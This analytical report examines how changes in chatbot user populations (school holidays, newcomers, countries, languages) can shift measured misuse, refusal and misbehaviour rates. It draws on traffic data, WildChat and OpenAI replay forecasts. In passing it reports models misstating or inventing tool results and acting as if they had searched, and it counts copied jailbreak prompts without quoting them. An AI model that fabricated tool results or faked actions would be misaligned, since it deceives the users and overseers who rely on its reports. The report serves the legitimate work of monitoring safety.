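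*Demand for LLMs* (2025) gives token counts for some of the largest apps on OpenRouter in one week of April 2025. Chub AI, where people chat with fictional characters, used 17.4 billion tokens. OpenRouter's own chat page used 13.4 billion, and Fraction AI, where AI agents compete with each other, used 8.1 billion. Students would probably be most likely to ask for homework help on the chat page, which handled about 1.9 billion tokens a day across all models. Daily use of OpenAI's models fell by about 43 billion tokens between May and June. Even if every user of the chat page had been a student and had stopped using it, this would explain less than a twentieth of the fall.

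The timing is also odd, because Giles describes a plunge in early June and a fall caused by students should be gradual. US universities finish at different times between early May and June, and schools break up over several weeks. The weekend dips, which Futurism also mentions, would fit office workers and business software just as well as students.

Perhaps usage was unusually high in May rather than unusually low in June. DataFunTalk's *What 2025's AI API Market Data Reveals* says that use of GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, was volatile and spiked in May, which it attributes to marketing. It also says that total traffic on OpenRouter held steady at around 2 trillion tokens a week after the first quarter. If students had left, Google's and Anthropic's models should have lost them too. This source is a second-hand summary with little detail, so I would check its claims before relying on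 them.

The release of GPT-5 in August is a simpler explanation for part of the September rebound. According to TechRadar's breakdown, GPT-5 accounted for 18.7 billion of the 78.3 billion tokens on 18 September, so almost a quarter of that day's traffic came from a model that wasn't available in May.

Price changes can have a much bigger effect on use than the one newspapers attributed to school holidays. OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, in the middle of the summer holidays. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. If a discount had ended on 1 June, the drop in use on the chart would have looked like one caused by the end of term.

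Total developer traffic grew in June 2026. Digital Today reported that OpenRouter's weekly total rose from 44.6 trillion to 47.1 trillion tokens in the middle of the month. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) recorded a 29% rise on a similar service over the whole month. These figures don't support the claim that developer traffic collapses when schools close. They don't rule out a seasonal fall, though, because OpenRouter's traffic had grown more than twentyfold in about a year, and growth that fast could easily hide the loss of some students.

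The newspapers were probably right that students use ChatGPT less in summer, since OpenAI's homework figures show a large drop in 2026. But the OpenRouter data aren't good evidence for it. If a safety team used them to estimate its share of students, it would mistake the effects of changing prices, apps and new models for changes in student use.

### What web-traffic panels measure

Similarweb, a web analytics company, estimates visits to chatgpt.com itself, which is closer to what a monitor needs. It records the web addresses visited by a panel of millions of internet users, along with some information about their age and sex. It combines this with public information and data that websites share directly, then scales the result up to whole countries. The estimate can be wrong if the panel differs from the population, or if its members change their habits in a way that other people don't.

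Similarweb's figures started the theory of a summer slump. In *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month*, the company estimated that worldwide visits fell by 9.7% in June 2023 and 9.6% in July, and asked whether the dip would return every year. *ChatGPT Starts to Bounce Back in US as School Year Resumes* reported that US traffic fell by 10% in May, 15% in June and 4% in July, and that the share of users aged 18 to 24 fell from almost 30% in April to less than 27% in July.

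Young adults alone can't explain the whole drop, which came to about 27% over the three months (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.96 = 0.73). If visits per user were the same at every age, visits fell by about a third among people aged 18 to 24 and by nearly a quarter among older people. Older people were the larger group, so they account for roughly 60% of the lost visits. Some of them may have been students or teachers, and Similarweb doesn't track under-18s, who might have shown the biggest fall. Even so, something else was probably reducing traffic as well.

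The next year's data support the same conclusion. ChatGPT's traffic didn't recover when students returned in the autumn of 2023, and it passed its old peak only in May 2024. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Continued to Gain Traffic in June, Beating the "Summer Slump"* (2024) projected that traffic would rise 15.6% from May to June 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o and moved ChatGPT to a new web address. Visits to Google's Gemini fell by 16.6% in the same month, under the same school calendar.

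Changes in traffic around Christmas have been just as inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reported Similarweb estimates that visits to ChatGPT fell by 5.59% in December 2025, while visits to Gemini rose by 28.38%. Visits to ChatGPT had already declined in November, before the holidays, and they recovered in January. Aigazine, a news site, attributes a dip in total visits to AI services around the New Year largely to the holidays. That may be right, but a company can't assume that its own traffic will follow the total.

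Growth makes these dips harder to see. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* gives Similarweb's figure of 9.5 billion visits a month to generative AI websites between June 2025 and May 2026, up 70% on the previous year. That works out to about 4.5% growth a month. A 4% holiday drop would nearly cancel a month's growth, so the chart would look almost flat.

Web panels also miss people who use an app. When Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, released its app in 2023, visits to its website dipped, but Similarweb thought app use may have more than made up for the drop. A student who switches from the website to a phone app during the holidays would likewise disappear from the web figures. The figures also exclude software that calls a model through a company's programming interface.

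The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, has used the same data to measure chatbot use. Its *How people are using GenAI chatbots* calculates the share of the population in 37 countries that visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini each month from February 2024 to March 2026. It counts anyone who visited more than one of them only once. Because the measure combines the three chatbots, a move from ChatGPT to Gemini isn't mistaken for a fall in chatbot use.

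The measure agrees fairly well with other sources. Its correlation is 0.63 with a Eurostat survey and 0.78 with Microsoft's estimates. But these correlations compare countries with each other, so they don't show that the measure can follow seasonal changes within a country. It would probably miss many of them, because someone who visits once a month counts as much as someone who visits every day. A student who goes from 40 visits in May to one in July doesn't change the total. Monthly figures also can't show how use differs between weekdays and weekends.

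### What a change in volume can reveal about the user mix

A fall in traffic limits how the user mix can have changed, but the limits are often very wide. Suppose students start with a share *s* of visits, total visits then fall by a fraction *d*, and no group makes more visits than before. If students account for the whole fall, their new share is (*s* − *d*)/(1 − *d*), as long as *d* is no larger than *s*. If they account for none of it, their new share is *s*/(1 − *d*).

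For the US in the summer of 2023, we can use people aged 18 to 24 as a rough stand-in for students, with *s* at about 0.30 and *d* at about 0.27. The formulas then give a summer share between about 5% and 41%. According to Similarweb's age data, the actual share was just under 27%, close to the starting 30%. An analyst without the age data who saw traffic fall by a quarter and assumed that the students had gone would have been badly wrong about the user mix.

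The mix of users can also change when total traffic doesn't. If 100,000 students arrive in the week that 100,000 office workers go on holiday, and both groups use the service equally often, traffic stays the same. The crude misuse rate could still rise or fall, depending on which group attempts misuse more often.

Traffic volume is more useful for planning how many reviewers a team needs. A sudden change in traffic is also a good reason to check the user mix, but the team would need its own logs to do that, labeled by type of use and, if possible, type of account.

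## How do new users and new countries change the picture?

Most students who stop using a chatbot in June come back in September, so a safety rate that changed because they left should return to its old level. People who try a chatbot for the first time may stay for years, and the rate may then settle at a new level. For the first few months, the temporary change and the lasting one look the same on a chart.

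Suppose a chatbot's existing users attempt misuse in 5 of every 10,000 conversations and newcomers in 9 (invented rates). Between August and December, newcomers grow from 10% of traffic to 40%, and the crude misuse rate rises from 5.4 to 6.6. If the newcomers are students who leave in the summer, the rate will fall back to 5.4. If they stay and keep their habits, it will remain at 6.6. If they stay but start behaving like existing users, it will drift down to 5. The data up to December fit all three outcomes equally well. A second year of data would help, because a purely seasonal rise would recur the next autumn and the two December rates would match.

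Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, went from getting a wave of newcomers once a year to getting them all year. *The September that never ended* quotes the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, which describes new college students arriving every September without knowing the customs and the groups absorbing them within a few months. Then the internet provider AOL gave its customers access, and newcomers kept coming. According to Motherboard, the user Dave Fischer wrote that September 1993 would "go down in net history as the September that never ended".

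The Jargon File dates AOL's arrival on Usenet to September 1993, but *Eternal September*, a university web page that quotes Wikipedia, puts it in March 1994. Either way, someone watching Usenet in October 1993 had good reason to expect it to calm down by the new year, as it always had.

### Do users change, or do different people arrive?

To find out, a researcher has to follow individual users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this for Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using two samples of conversations from April to September 2024. They used the first, about 1,000 conversations from each day, to track the user population as a whole. The second contains every conversation that 11,905 people had in those six months. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have included few regular users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead selected about 250 people who had used it on exactly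 one day, about 250 who had used it on two, and so on up to 50 days or more.

The population changed quickly. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%. More involved research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. (All of these figures measure usage.)

Individual users changed much less than the population did. When Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last, messages became only 6–10% more complex, judging by sentence length. They estimated that the corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large as those within users. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large, and already appeared in people's earliest conversations.

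The population changed mainly because different people arrived. Hicke and Tomlinson looked separately at people who used Copilot on one to four days and so had little time to develop new habits. Those who first appeared later in the six months behaved differently from earlier arrivals, in the same direction as the population trend.

Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to observe people from their first conversation, so both samples leave out anyone who used Copilot between January and March. This excludes Copilot's established users. If their habits changed as little as those of the sampled users, the trend across the whole service was probably weaker than the one in the sample.

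The study also can't show whether the later arrivals were a lasting change. Many of them first appeared during the summer holidays or at the start of term, and the data include no second summer for comparison. Someone who starts using Copilot in September to write essays may stop in June.

A safety team could borrow the method. If the misuse rate rises across a service but stays flat among people who have used it all along, newcomers are the likeliest cause, since a worse model should usually affect established users too. (A fault that affects only homework questions might still miss them.)

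Occasional users also bring up different topics from regular users. Pornographic content was the subject of 0.6% of conversations among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, and about 0.2% among those who used it on 26 days or more. These figures measure topics rather than misuse, but an influx of occasional users could raise the number of conversations that a grader flags for sexual content, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

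### When all the users change together

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that individual users greatly changed how they used ChatGPT over a longer period. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays for small online tasks, and asked for their full ChatGPT histories. This gave them 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model classified each conversation by whether the user was mainly asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing feelings and reflections. The expressive share grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country.

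Newcomers can't explain this rise. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The expressive share rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3), and it rose for 81% of the users.

They also compared cohorts, groups of people who started in the same period. The 2022–23 and 2024 cohorts followed almost the same curve through calendar time, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average gap of 2.7 points. The gap is more informative than the correlation, because any two lines that rise steadily are highly correlated, even if one is far above the other.

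If users gradually learn to confide in a chatbot, those with an extra year of practice should be about 8 points ahead, based on the pace of 13.7 points in 20 months. The gap was only 2.7 points, so the main cause of the change was probably something that affected everyone on the same dates, such as new models with a more conversational style. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella leave both explanations open.

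They have good reason to be cautious. The time since someone joined is always today's date minus the joining date, so the three effects are hard to separate. Write the expressive share as

share = *a* × (time since joining) + *b* × (joining date) + *c* × (today's date).

Adding 1 to *a* and *b* and subtracting 1 from *c* gives the same share for every user on every date, so more data can't show which values are right. An analyst has to assume something about at least one of the effects, such as that the joining date makes no difference. People who joined in 2024 may have been more expressive from the start, by just enough to make up for their lack of practice, but that would be quite a coincidence.

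The expressive label is also unreliable. When one author checked a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations the model had labelled expressive were. Most of the others were ordinary requests, and many probably included personal details. The true share is therefore lower than a fifth, and part of the rise could come from people adding more background to their questions. The participants may also be unusual, since they do paid work online and people who had given up on ChatGPT couldn't take part.

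Even so, the two studies are compatible. At a steady pace, 13.7 points in 20 months is about 4 points in six months. That is much smaller than the 13-point fall in factual lookups on Copilot, but it adds up if it continues. The studies measure different habits, and a person can keep bringing the same kinds of task to a chatbot while telling it more about herself each year. ChatGPT also went through several generations of models during the longer study.

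A change like the one in the four countries is the harder case for a safety team, because the rate would rise in every cohort on the same dates, just as it would with a faulty new model. Adjusting for newcomers would remove almost none of the rise. The rise could be substantial, because Sharma and colleagues found much more potential for harm in conversations about relationships than in those about software.

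### What the newest Claude users do

Companies can also compare new and long-standing users at the same point in time. In its February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest Claude.ai users and 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or suggestions for party food, while longer-standing users were more likely to be revising manuscripts or doing AI research.

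These figures don't show that today's newcomers will have more serious conversations in a year. Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been different from the start. Its sample also leaves out everyone who signed up a year ago and has since stopped using Claude, which creates survivorship bias.

Survivorship alone could produce the whole gap. For example, 1,000 people might sign up, of whom 440 have only personal conversations and 560 have none, and nobody changes how they use the model. If 39% of the first group and 50% of the second are still there after a year (invented figures), about 172 personal users and 280 others remain. Personal use then falls from 44% to 38% of conversations, assuming everyone has the same number of conversations.

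The gap is also too small for newcomers to change the user mix much. If brand-new users replaced year-old ones in a fifth of all traffic, personal use would rise by only 1.2 points. Between November and February it rose by 7 points, from 35% to 42%. Part of that rise came from the fall in coursework, which meant the other shares had to grow. If work and personal use had kept the same ratio, personal use would have reached 38%. Newcomers probably explain only part of the remaining 4 points, so people who already had accounts in November must also have changed what they used Claude for.

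The newest users in February may also differ from those in other months. They included people who had just seen Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, whereas newcomers in September might include many students with coursework to do. An estimate of newcomers' effect based on one month's arrivals could easily be wrong for the next month.

### Countries with different calendars

As a chatbot spreads to new countries, the mix of school calendars and holidays among its users changes. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) compared each country's use of Claude with the level expected from its working-age population in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore, 0.36 times in Indonesia, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. The countries with the lowest relative use have the most room for growth.

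People in different countries also tend to use Claude differently. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found that coursework made up a larger share of conversations in lower-income countries, with the largest share in Indonesia. Anthropic suggests that the free version of Claude may be good enough for coursework but less suited to complex jobs such as software engineering. People in richer countries may also have more free time and better internet access for personal use.

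If a service grows mainly in countries where coursework makes up a large share of use, its seasonal swing could grow too. In the earlier calculation, a 60% fall in coursework cut its share of traffic from 19% to 8.6%, or by about 10 points. If coursework started at a hypothetical 30% of traffic, the same fall would cut its share to 14.6%, or by about 15 points.

Growth may not have this effect everywhere. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide, so new Indian users could bring more programming as well as more homework. Anthropic expects use to shift from coursework towards personal purposes as countries become richer. Since the weekend rise in personal use is largest in high-income countries, growth in other countries could shrink the weekly swing while increasing the yearly one.

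The effects of different countries' holidays can also cancel out. Schools in Brazil and Australia have a long break around December and January, while most schools in Europe and North America have theirs in July and August. Consider a hypothetical service with a northern and a southern half, each with 30 coursework conversations and 70 others per day in term time, and 12 and 70 in the holidays. In July the north is on holiday, and coursework makes up 42 of 182 conversations, or 23%. In January the south is on holiday, and the share is again 23%. Comparing only the worldwide figures for January and July would show no seasonal change, although the share moves between 15% and 30% in each half.

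A safety rate can hide local changes in the same way. If students in one half of the world attempted misuse more often during their holidays, a worldwide rate would dilute the rise with conversations from the half where term was under way. Separate rates for each country would reveal the rise if each country had enough traffic.

Religious holidays can be harder to match from one year to the next. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year in the Western calendar. It filled almost all of March in 2025 but will fall mostly in February in 2027. If people use chatbots differently during Ramadan, an analyst comparing March 2025 with March 2027 could mistake that difference for a trend.

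Country figures also have problems, especially for small places. Anthropic left the Seychelles and the US state of Wyoming out of its geographic analysis because much of their traffic during the week studied was abusive. It also removed every conversation that its systems had flagged as a possible violation of its rules. This makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but readers can't tell from the published shares whether misuse rose in a country as it gained users.

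Companies can also change a country's user mix by giving away access. In January 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in Rwanda, with the government and the training provider ALX, that gives some graduates of an AI course a year of Claude Pro, its paid plan. The announcement included no user numbers, so the effect on Rwandan traffic is unclear. People who start together also lose their access together a year later, so an offer like this could cause a rise and then a fall in usage that would look seasonal on a chart.

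### How one source can create a trend

Researchers without access to company logs often use WildChat, whose volunteers got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. The larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs from April 2023 to July 2025. WildChat's users are unusual and their mix changes abruptly, which limits how well the dataset can separate seasonal changes from lasting ones, even though it covers more than two years.

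Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with their Copilot data. Among occasional users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

A lot of WildChat traffic also doesn't look like conversation. Of all entries, 39% open with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that software sent many of them. The most common of these templates mostly arrived in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only the earlier data for their main analysis.

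WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which changes when they switch networks. A student who goes home for the summer could therefore look like one user who left and another who joined. This would be a particular problem for studies of the effect of school holidays.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) show how much a single source can distort a trend. They took about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 and had a language model rate each person's skill with the chatbot, from minimal to high. The share of people with minimal skill rose sharply from April 2025, which made it look as if many beginners had arrived.

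Much of that rise came from one chatbot called Zexy, which took part in group chats for the game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof think someone was running it on WildChat's free service. Their sample contains 1,654 Zexy conversations, all from April to July 2025, or about 41% of everything they sampled from those months. The model rated 64% of the Zexy conversations as minimal. Without them, the share of minimal users still rises, but much more slowly.

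The apparent fall in the share of people with moderate skill was due entirely to a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney. Versions of it appeared in 4,335 conversations, all from before October 2024, and the model rated the user's skill as moderate in 98% of them. The share fell when people stopped using the prompt.

Potts and Sudhof left both groups out of most of their analysis, but they don't think this is always right, because real services get traffic like this. As with the user mix, a safety team should count Zexy's conversations when it measures total harm, but leave them out when it asks whether people in general have changed.

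*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat-4.8M and found that people were expressing themselves more over time. This fits the pattern in the four-country study. But the data run to July 2025, well into the period with the bursts of templates, and a few thousand similar conversations could change the trend in a subset of this size. The number of separate sources that contributed to the rise is worth checking.

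### How different are prompts from different times and places?

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares sets of English prompts from an earlier version of WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. The comparison uses a measure called MAUVE, which is near 1 when two sets have a similar mix of content and near 0 when they have little in common. Random samples of the whole dataset scored 0.96 against each other.

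Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and the score tended to fall as the gap between the periods grew. The data cover only about 13 months, too short a period to tell whether prompts become similar again when the same season returns. Prompts from groups of users who had joined at different times, or who sent prompts at different rates, scored 0.61. Prompts from different places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo, scored only 0.05.

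Seegmiller and Preum then tested whether these differences affect how well a model answers. They trained small models on prompts from one period, group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. Each model competed against one that had trained on the right kind of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Models trained on earlier prompts lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Those trained on the wrong group of users or the wrong place lost 88% and won no more than 2%. (These figures measure the quality of answers, not safety.)

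The results for places are so extreme that repeated prompts may explain part of them. If one person in Tokyo sent thousands of nearly identical prompts, a model trained on Tokyo's data would have been tested on almost the same prompts it was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often repeated templates. Commercial chatbots also learn from much broader data than these small models did, so they would probably lose less quality in a new country.

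Differences between the prompts matter more for safety monitoring. If a team has checked its grader only on conversations from California, rapid growth in Japan could change the measured misuse rate through grader error alone.

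## Have misuse, refusal and misbehaviour rates been seen to move with the users?

Safety rates can change when the conversations change, even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues have the clearest evidence, because they ran the same ChatGPT models on conversations from different months. Data on refusals also support this. Whether the rates change with the seasons is much less certain, because none of the chatbot studies below reports how a safety rate changed over two full years.

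### Replaying old conversations through a new model

In a study that didn't look at seasons, Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They picked users' messages at random from recent traffic and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next response, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses flagged for each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same graders measured the rate of each kind in real traffic.

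For example, a student might have asked GPT-5 for help with an essay in October and then, in her third message, for a quotation to support it. The replay gives GPT-5.1 the conversation up to and including that request. If GPT-5.1 supplies a quotation and its reasoning shows that it made it up, the response counts as a fabricated fact. The student never sees this response, so the replay can't show how she would have reacted.

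OpenAI puts the median forecast error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the forecasts were right about the direction 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, partly because many of the rates barely changed.

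### Changes during a single model's deployment

Williams and colleagues also compared how much the rates varied while one model was in use with how much they changed from each model to the next. They expressed every change as a factor, so that a fall from 20 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 20. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between consecutive deployments, but above the 75th percentile the changes between deployments were larger.

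Taken at face value, this means that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour depends more on the week than on the model, although the biggest jumps tend to come with a new model. There are several reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

Chance is one possible explanation for the weekly variation within deployments. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations from almost 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if spread evenly. GPT-5 produced disallowed sexual content in 69.4 of every 100,000 responses, which is about ten flagged responses a week. At that average, chance alone would typically make the highest of 14 weeks about three times the lowest. Unsafe help with self-harm, at 5.6 per 100,000, comes to less than one case a week. Williams and colleagues dropped weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations, which removes the noisiest weeks but leaves the small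 counts in the others. If they compared neighbouring models by their averages, chance would inflate the variation within deployments more than the variation between them, because a week has far fewer cases than a whole deployment.

OpenAI also changed its system prompts, the instructions it places before every conversation, while the models were in use. Williams and colleagues warn that these updates and other adjustments confound the comparison. A rise in a rate in October could be due to a new instruction rather than new users.

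The period is also too short to show a yearly pattern. The full study runs from August to March, but the weekly comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because its two weeks of data cover too little of its deployment. The weekly comparison therefore includes only one autumn term, almost all of it while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were in use, and one Christmas, while GPT-5.2 was in use.

### The same model on different conversations

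Replays can avoid some of these problems because the model stays fixed while the conversations change. They help explain why the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 in December.

The table gives the replayed rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues compared most closely. Each pair of simulated rates they published is interpreted here as the old and new models' rates when answering the old model's conversations, which fits how they describe their forecasts.

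| Flagged responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.1, November–December conversations | GPT-5.2, November–December conversations | GPT-5.2, December–January conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 56.2 | 37.8 | 100.3 |
| Harassment | 34.2 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| Hate | 37.9 | 27.6 | 14.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 30.4 | 22.3 | 19.7 |
| Help with violent crime | 14.8 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
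| Graphic violence | 10.0 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Help with self-harm | 7.3 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Extremism | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

On the same November and December conversations, GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 in all nine categories. On conversations from its own deployment, its rate of sexual content was 2.7 times as high as on the earlier ones, and its rate of help with violent crime was more than four times as high. If each replay used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations in the sample, the two rates for sexual content come from about 75 and 200 flagged responses, a gap that chance would almost never produce. (The self-harm rates come from about 3 and 12, so they are much less certain.)

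So the December rise seems to have come from the conversations rather than from a more permissive model. It resembles the worked example in which a safeguard cut the misuse rate in every group while the overall rate went up.

The Christmas holidays are one possible reason for the change, but they don't explain everything in the table. The rate of hateful content roughly halved between the same two sets of conversations, so people can't have asked for more of every kind of forbidden content. The model may also have influenced what users asked for. A replayed conversation includes the earlier responses, and if GPT-5.2 wrote one explicit scene, the user may have asked for another. GPT-5.1 might have refused the first request, and the user might have stopped there. The replay changes only the last response, so it can't distinguish users who arrived with different intentions from users who adapted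 to the model.

Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-5.4 to find out why their forecasts were wrong. They replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and on its own conversations from March. The difference between the two replays measures the effect of the changed conversations. They then compared the March replay with real March traffic to measure how far the simulation differed from the live service.

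The simulation caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Even with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5, far more than the 30% rise that worried the team in the September example.

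The replays can also suggest that the model caused a change. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, at 206.8 per 100,000 responses. In replays of GPT-5.2's conversations, GPT-5.4's rate was 198.2, so a change in users can explain very little of the rise.

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, partly to make their forecasts more robust to seasonality, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. The most recent traffic is a good guide if use drifts gradually, but not just before a change of season, when a forecast for September would depend on August's conversations. Williams and colleagues say that their forecasts hold only for traffic similar to what they sampled.

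### Refusals by the same model over time

The best evidence on refusals is in an appendix to a study of another topic. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed English WildChat conversations with one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo, keeping only those in which OpenAI's moderation tool gave the first message a risk score above 0.01. This low threshold excludes clearly harmless requests. The refusal rate in these conversations rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024.

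The rise in refusals seems to have come from users making more of the requests that GPT-4 Turbo tended to refuse. Kireyev's statistical model predicted refusals from the content and risk score of the first message, and adding the date barely improved its predictions. A similar request was therefore about as likely to be refused in March as in November. An unannounced update to GPT-4 Turbo can't explain the rise, because Kireyev checked that at least 99.7% of the conversations came from the same version.

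A threefold rise is a very large mix effect, but it may not carry over to a commercial service. The data are a subset of WildChat deliberately selected for risky content, and 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once, so a few people repeating the same prompt could change the rate a lot. One request, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which a character is hypnotised into acting like a dog, appears word for word in ten conversations. The data also cover this part of the year only once, so the rise could be a trend, a seasonal effect or a passing fad.

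Kireyev mainly asked whether refusals drive users away. Language models' output is partly random, so the same request can be refused one time and answered the next. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, refused the *Encanto* request nine times out of ten. Kireyev compared very similar requests, some refused and some answered, to estimate how much a refusal reduces the chance that the user sends another message.

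For one version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced that chance by 7.6 percentage points among messages above the risk threshold in general WildChat traffic, and by 2.9 points in a separate sample made up entirely of such messages. These figures measure the effect of a refusal, not how often GPT-4o refused. The difference suggests that the same model's refusals affect different groups of users differently. But for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, the estimate was larger in the separate sample (4.9 points, compared with 1.0 in general traffic), and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

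How users react to a refusal also affects the misuse rate. In Kireyev's risky sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, which makes the model try again. Of the messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A stricter model could therefore raise the misuse rate per message among persistent users and lower it among those who give up. Its overall effect would depend on which group is more common that month.

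### Refusals in different languages

The mix of languages among users could also affect a refusal rate. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages, with 400 written answers in each. GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The questions were translations of one another, so these differences can't come from Zulu speakers asking about riskier subjects.

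Suppose a health chatbot built on GPT-4o had only English-speaking users and then grew until a tenth of its questions were in Zulu. At these rates, its refusal rate would rise from zero to 0.2%, and a monitor would start to see a few refusals.

This evidence is mostly historical. GPT-5.4 refused 2 of 3,600 questions, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The test also covers only medical questions, and the HealMed team notes that refusals may reflect the provider's policies as well as the model.

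### Refusals on a timetable

Some refusals happen at set times of year because companies schedule them. China holds its college entrance exam, the gaokao, every June, and several Chinese chatbots stop answering questions about photos during the exam so that candidates can't use them to cheat. Shan (2026) reports in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao told users in 2025 that this function was unavailable during exam hours. Kimi, DeepSeek and Doubao had similar restrictions.

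The restrictions returned in 2026. On the morning of 7 June, *Southern Metropolis Daily* reporters 伍 and 霍 sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper from outside an exam site in Shenzhen (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). Doubao replied that the function was closed during the exam and would reopen after each session. Once the exam had begun, they sent the same picture to Yuanbao, Qianwen and DeepSeek, which also declined.

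These tests show that the restrictions exist, but not how much they change any chatbot's refusal rate. The effect would depend partly on how the company counts refusals. When one reporter sent the picture to Doubao from an iPhone, she got a written explanation, which a grader could label as a refusal. When the other sent the same picture from a Huawei phone, the app rejected the upload. If a failed upload isn't recorded in the conversation log, it doesn't change the refusal rate, even though the user got no answer.

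Students who know about the restriction may not try, which would reduce the number of homework questions and also change the user mix. An analyst who didn't know about the exam could misread both changes. Analysts could mark the exam dates in advance, as with a tax deadline, but they would also need to check each company's plans. Two days before the 2026 exam, Shan cited a report in which Baidu said it had received no notice of restrictions on its chatbot.

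### Toxic messages and toxic replies

Evidence on misuse is weaker. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) used two automatic classifiers to measure how many messages were toxic in each month from April 2023 to April 2024. One or both classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies. Most of the flagged user messages were sexual, so these rates measure content and are only a rough guide to attempts to break the rules.

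In April and May 2023, toxic replies were more common than toxic messages from users. The share of replies that were toxic fell sharply after June and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. The share didn't rise again when students returned in September, which makes the update a more likely explanation than students leaving for the summer holidays, which began around the same time.

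At about the same time, the researchers suspended the GPT-4 version of WildChat's two chatbots from July to October because of its cost. Anyone who had come for GPT-4 had to use the older model or leave. The monthly figures therefore combine the effects of a new model, a summer holiday and the suspension.

Small groups of users can also have a large effect on the misuse rate. Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven popular jailbreak prompts, texts that people copy from social media to get around a model's rules, appeared in the dataset. The most common one appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users. All seven together appeared almost 10,000 times, from at most 1,300 of the dataset's roughly 205,000 users. If a few dozen of these people had exams in May or lost interest, the misuse rate could fall noticeably.

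In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. On every platform, the more toxic a user's messages were, the more toxic the model's replies tended to be, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. An influx of toxic users would therefore probably raise a service's rate of toxic replies, even if the model stayed the same.

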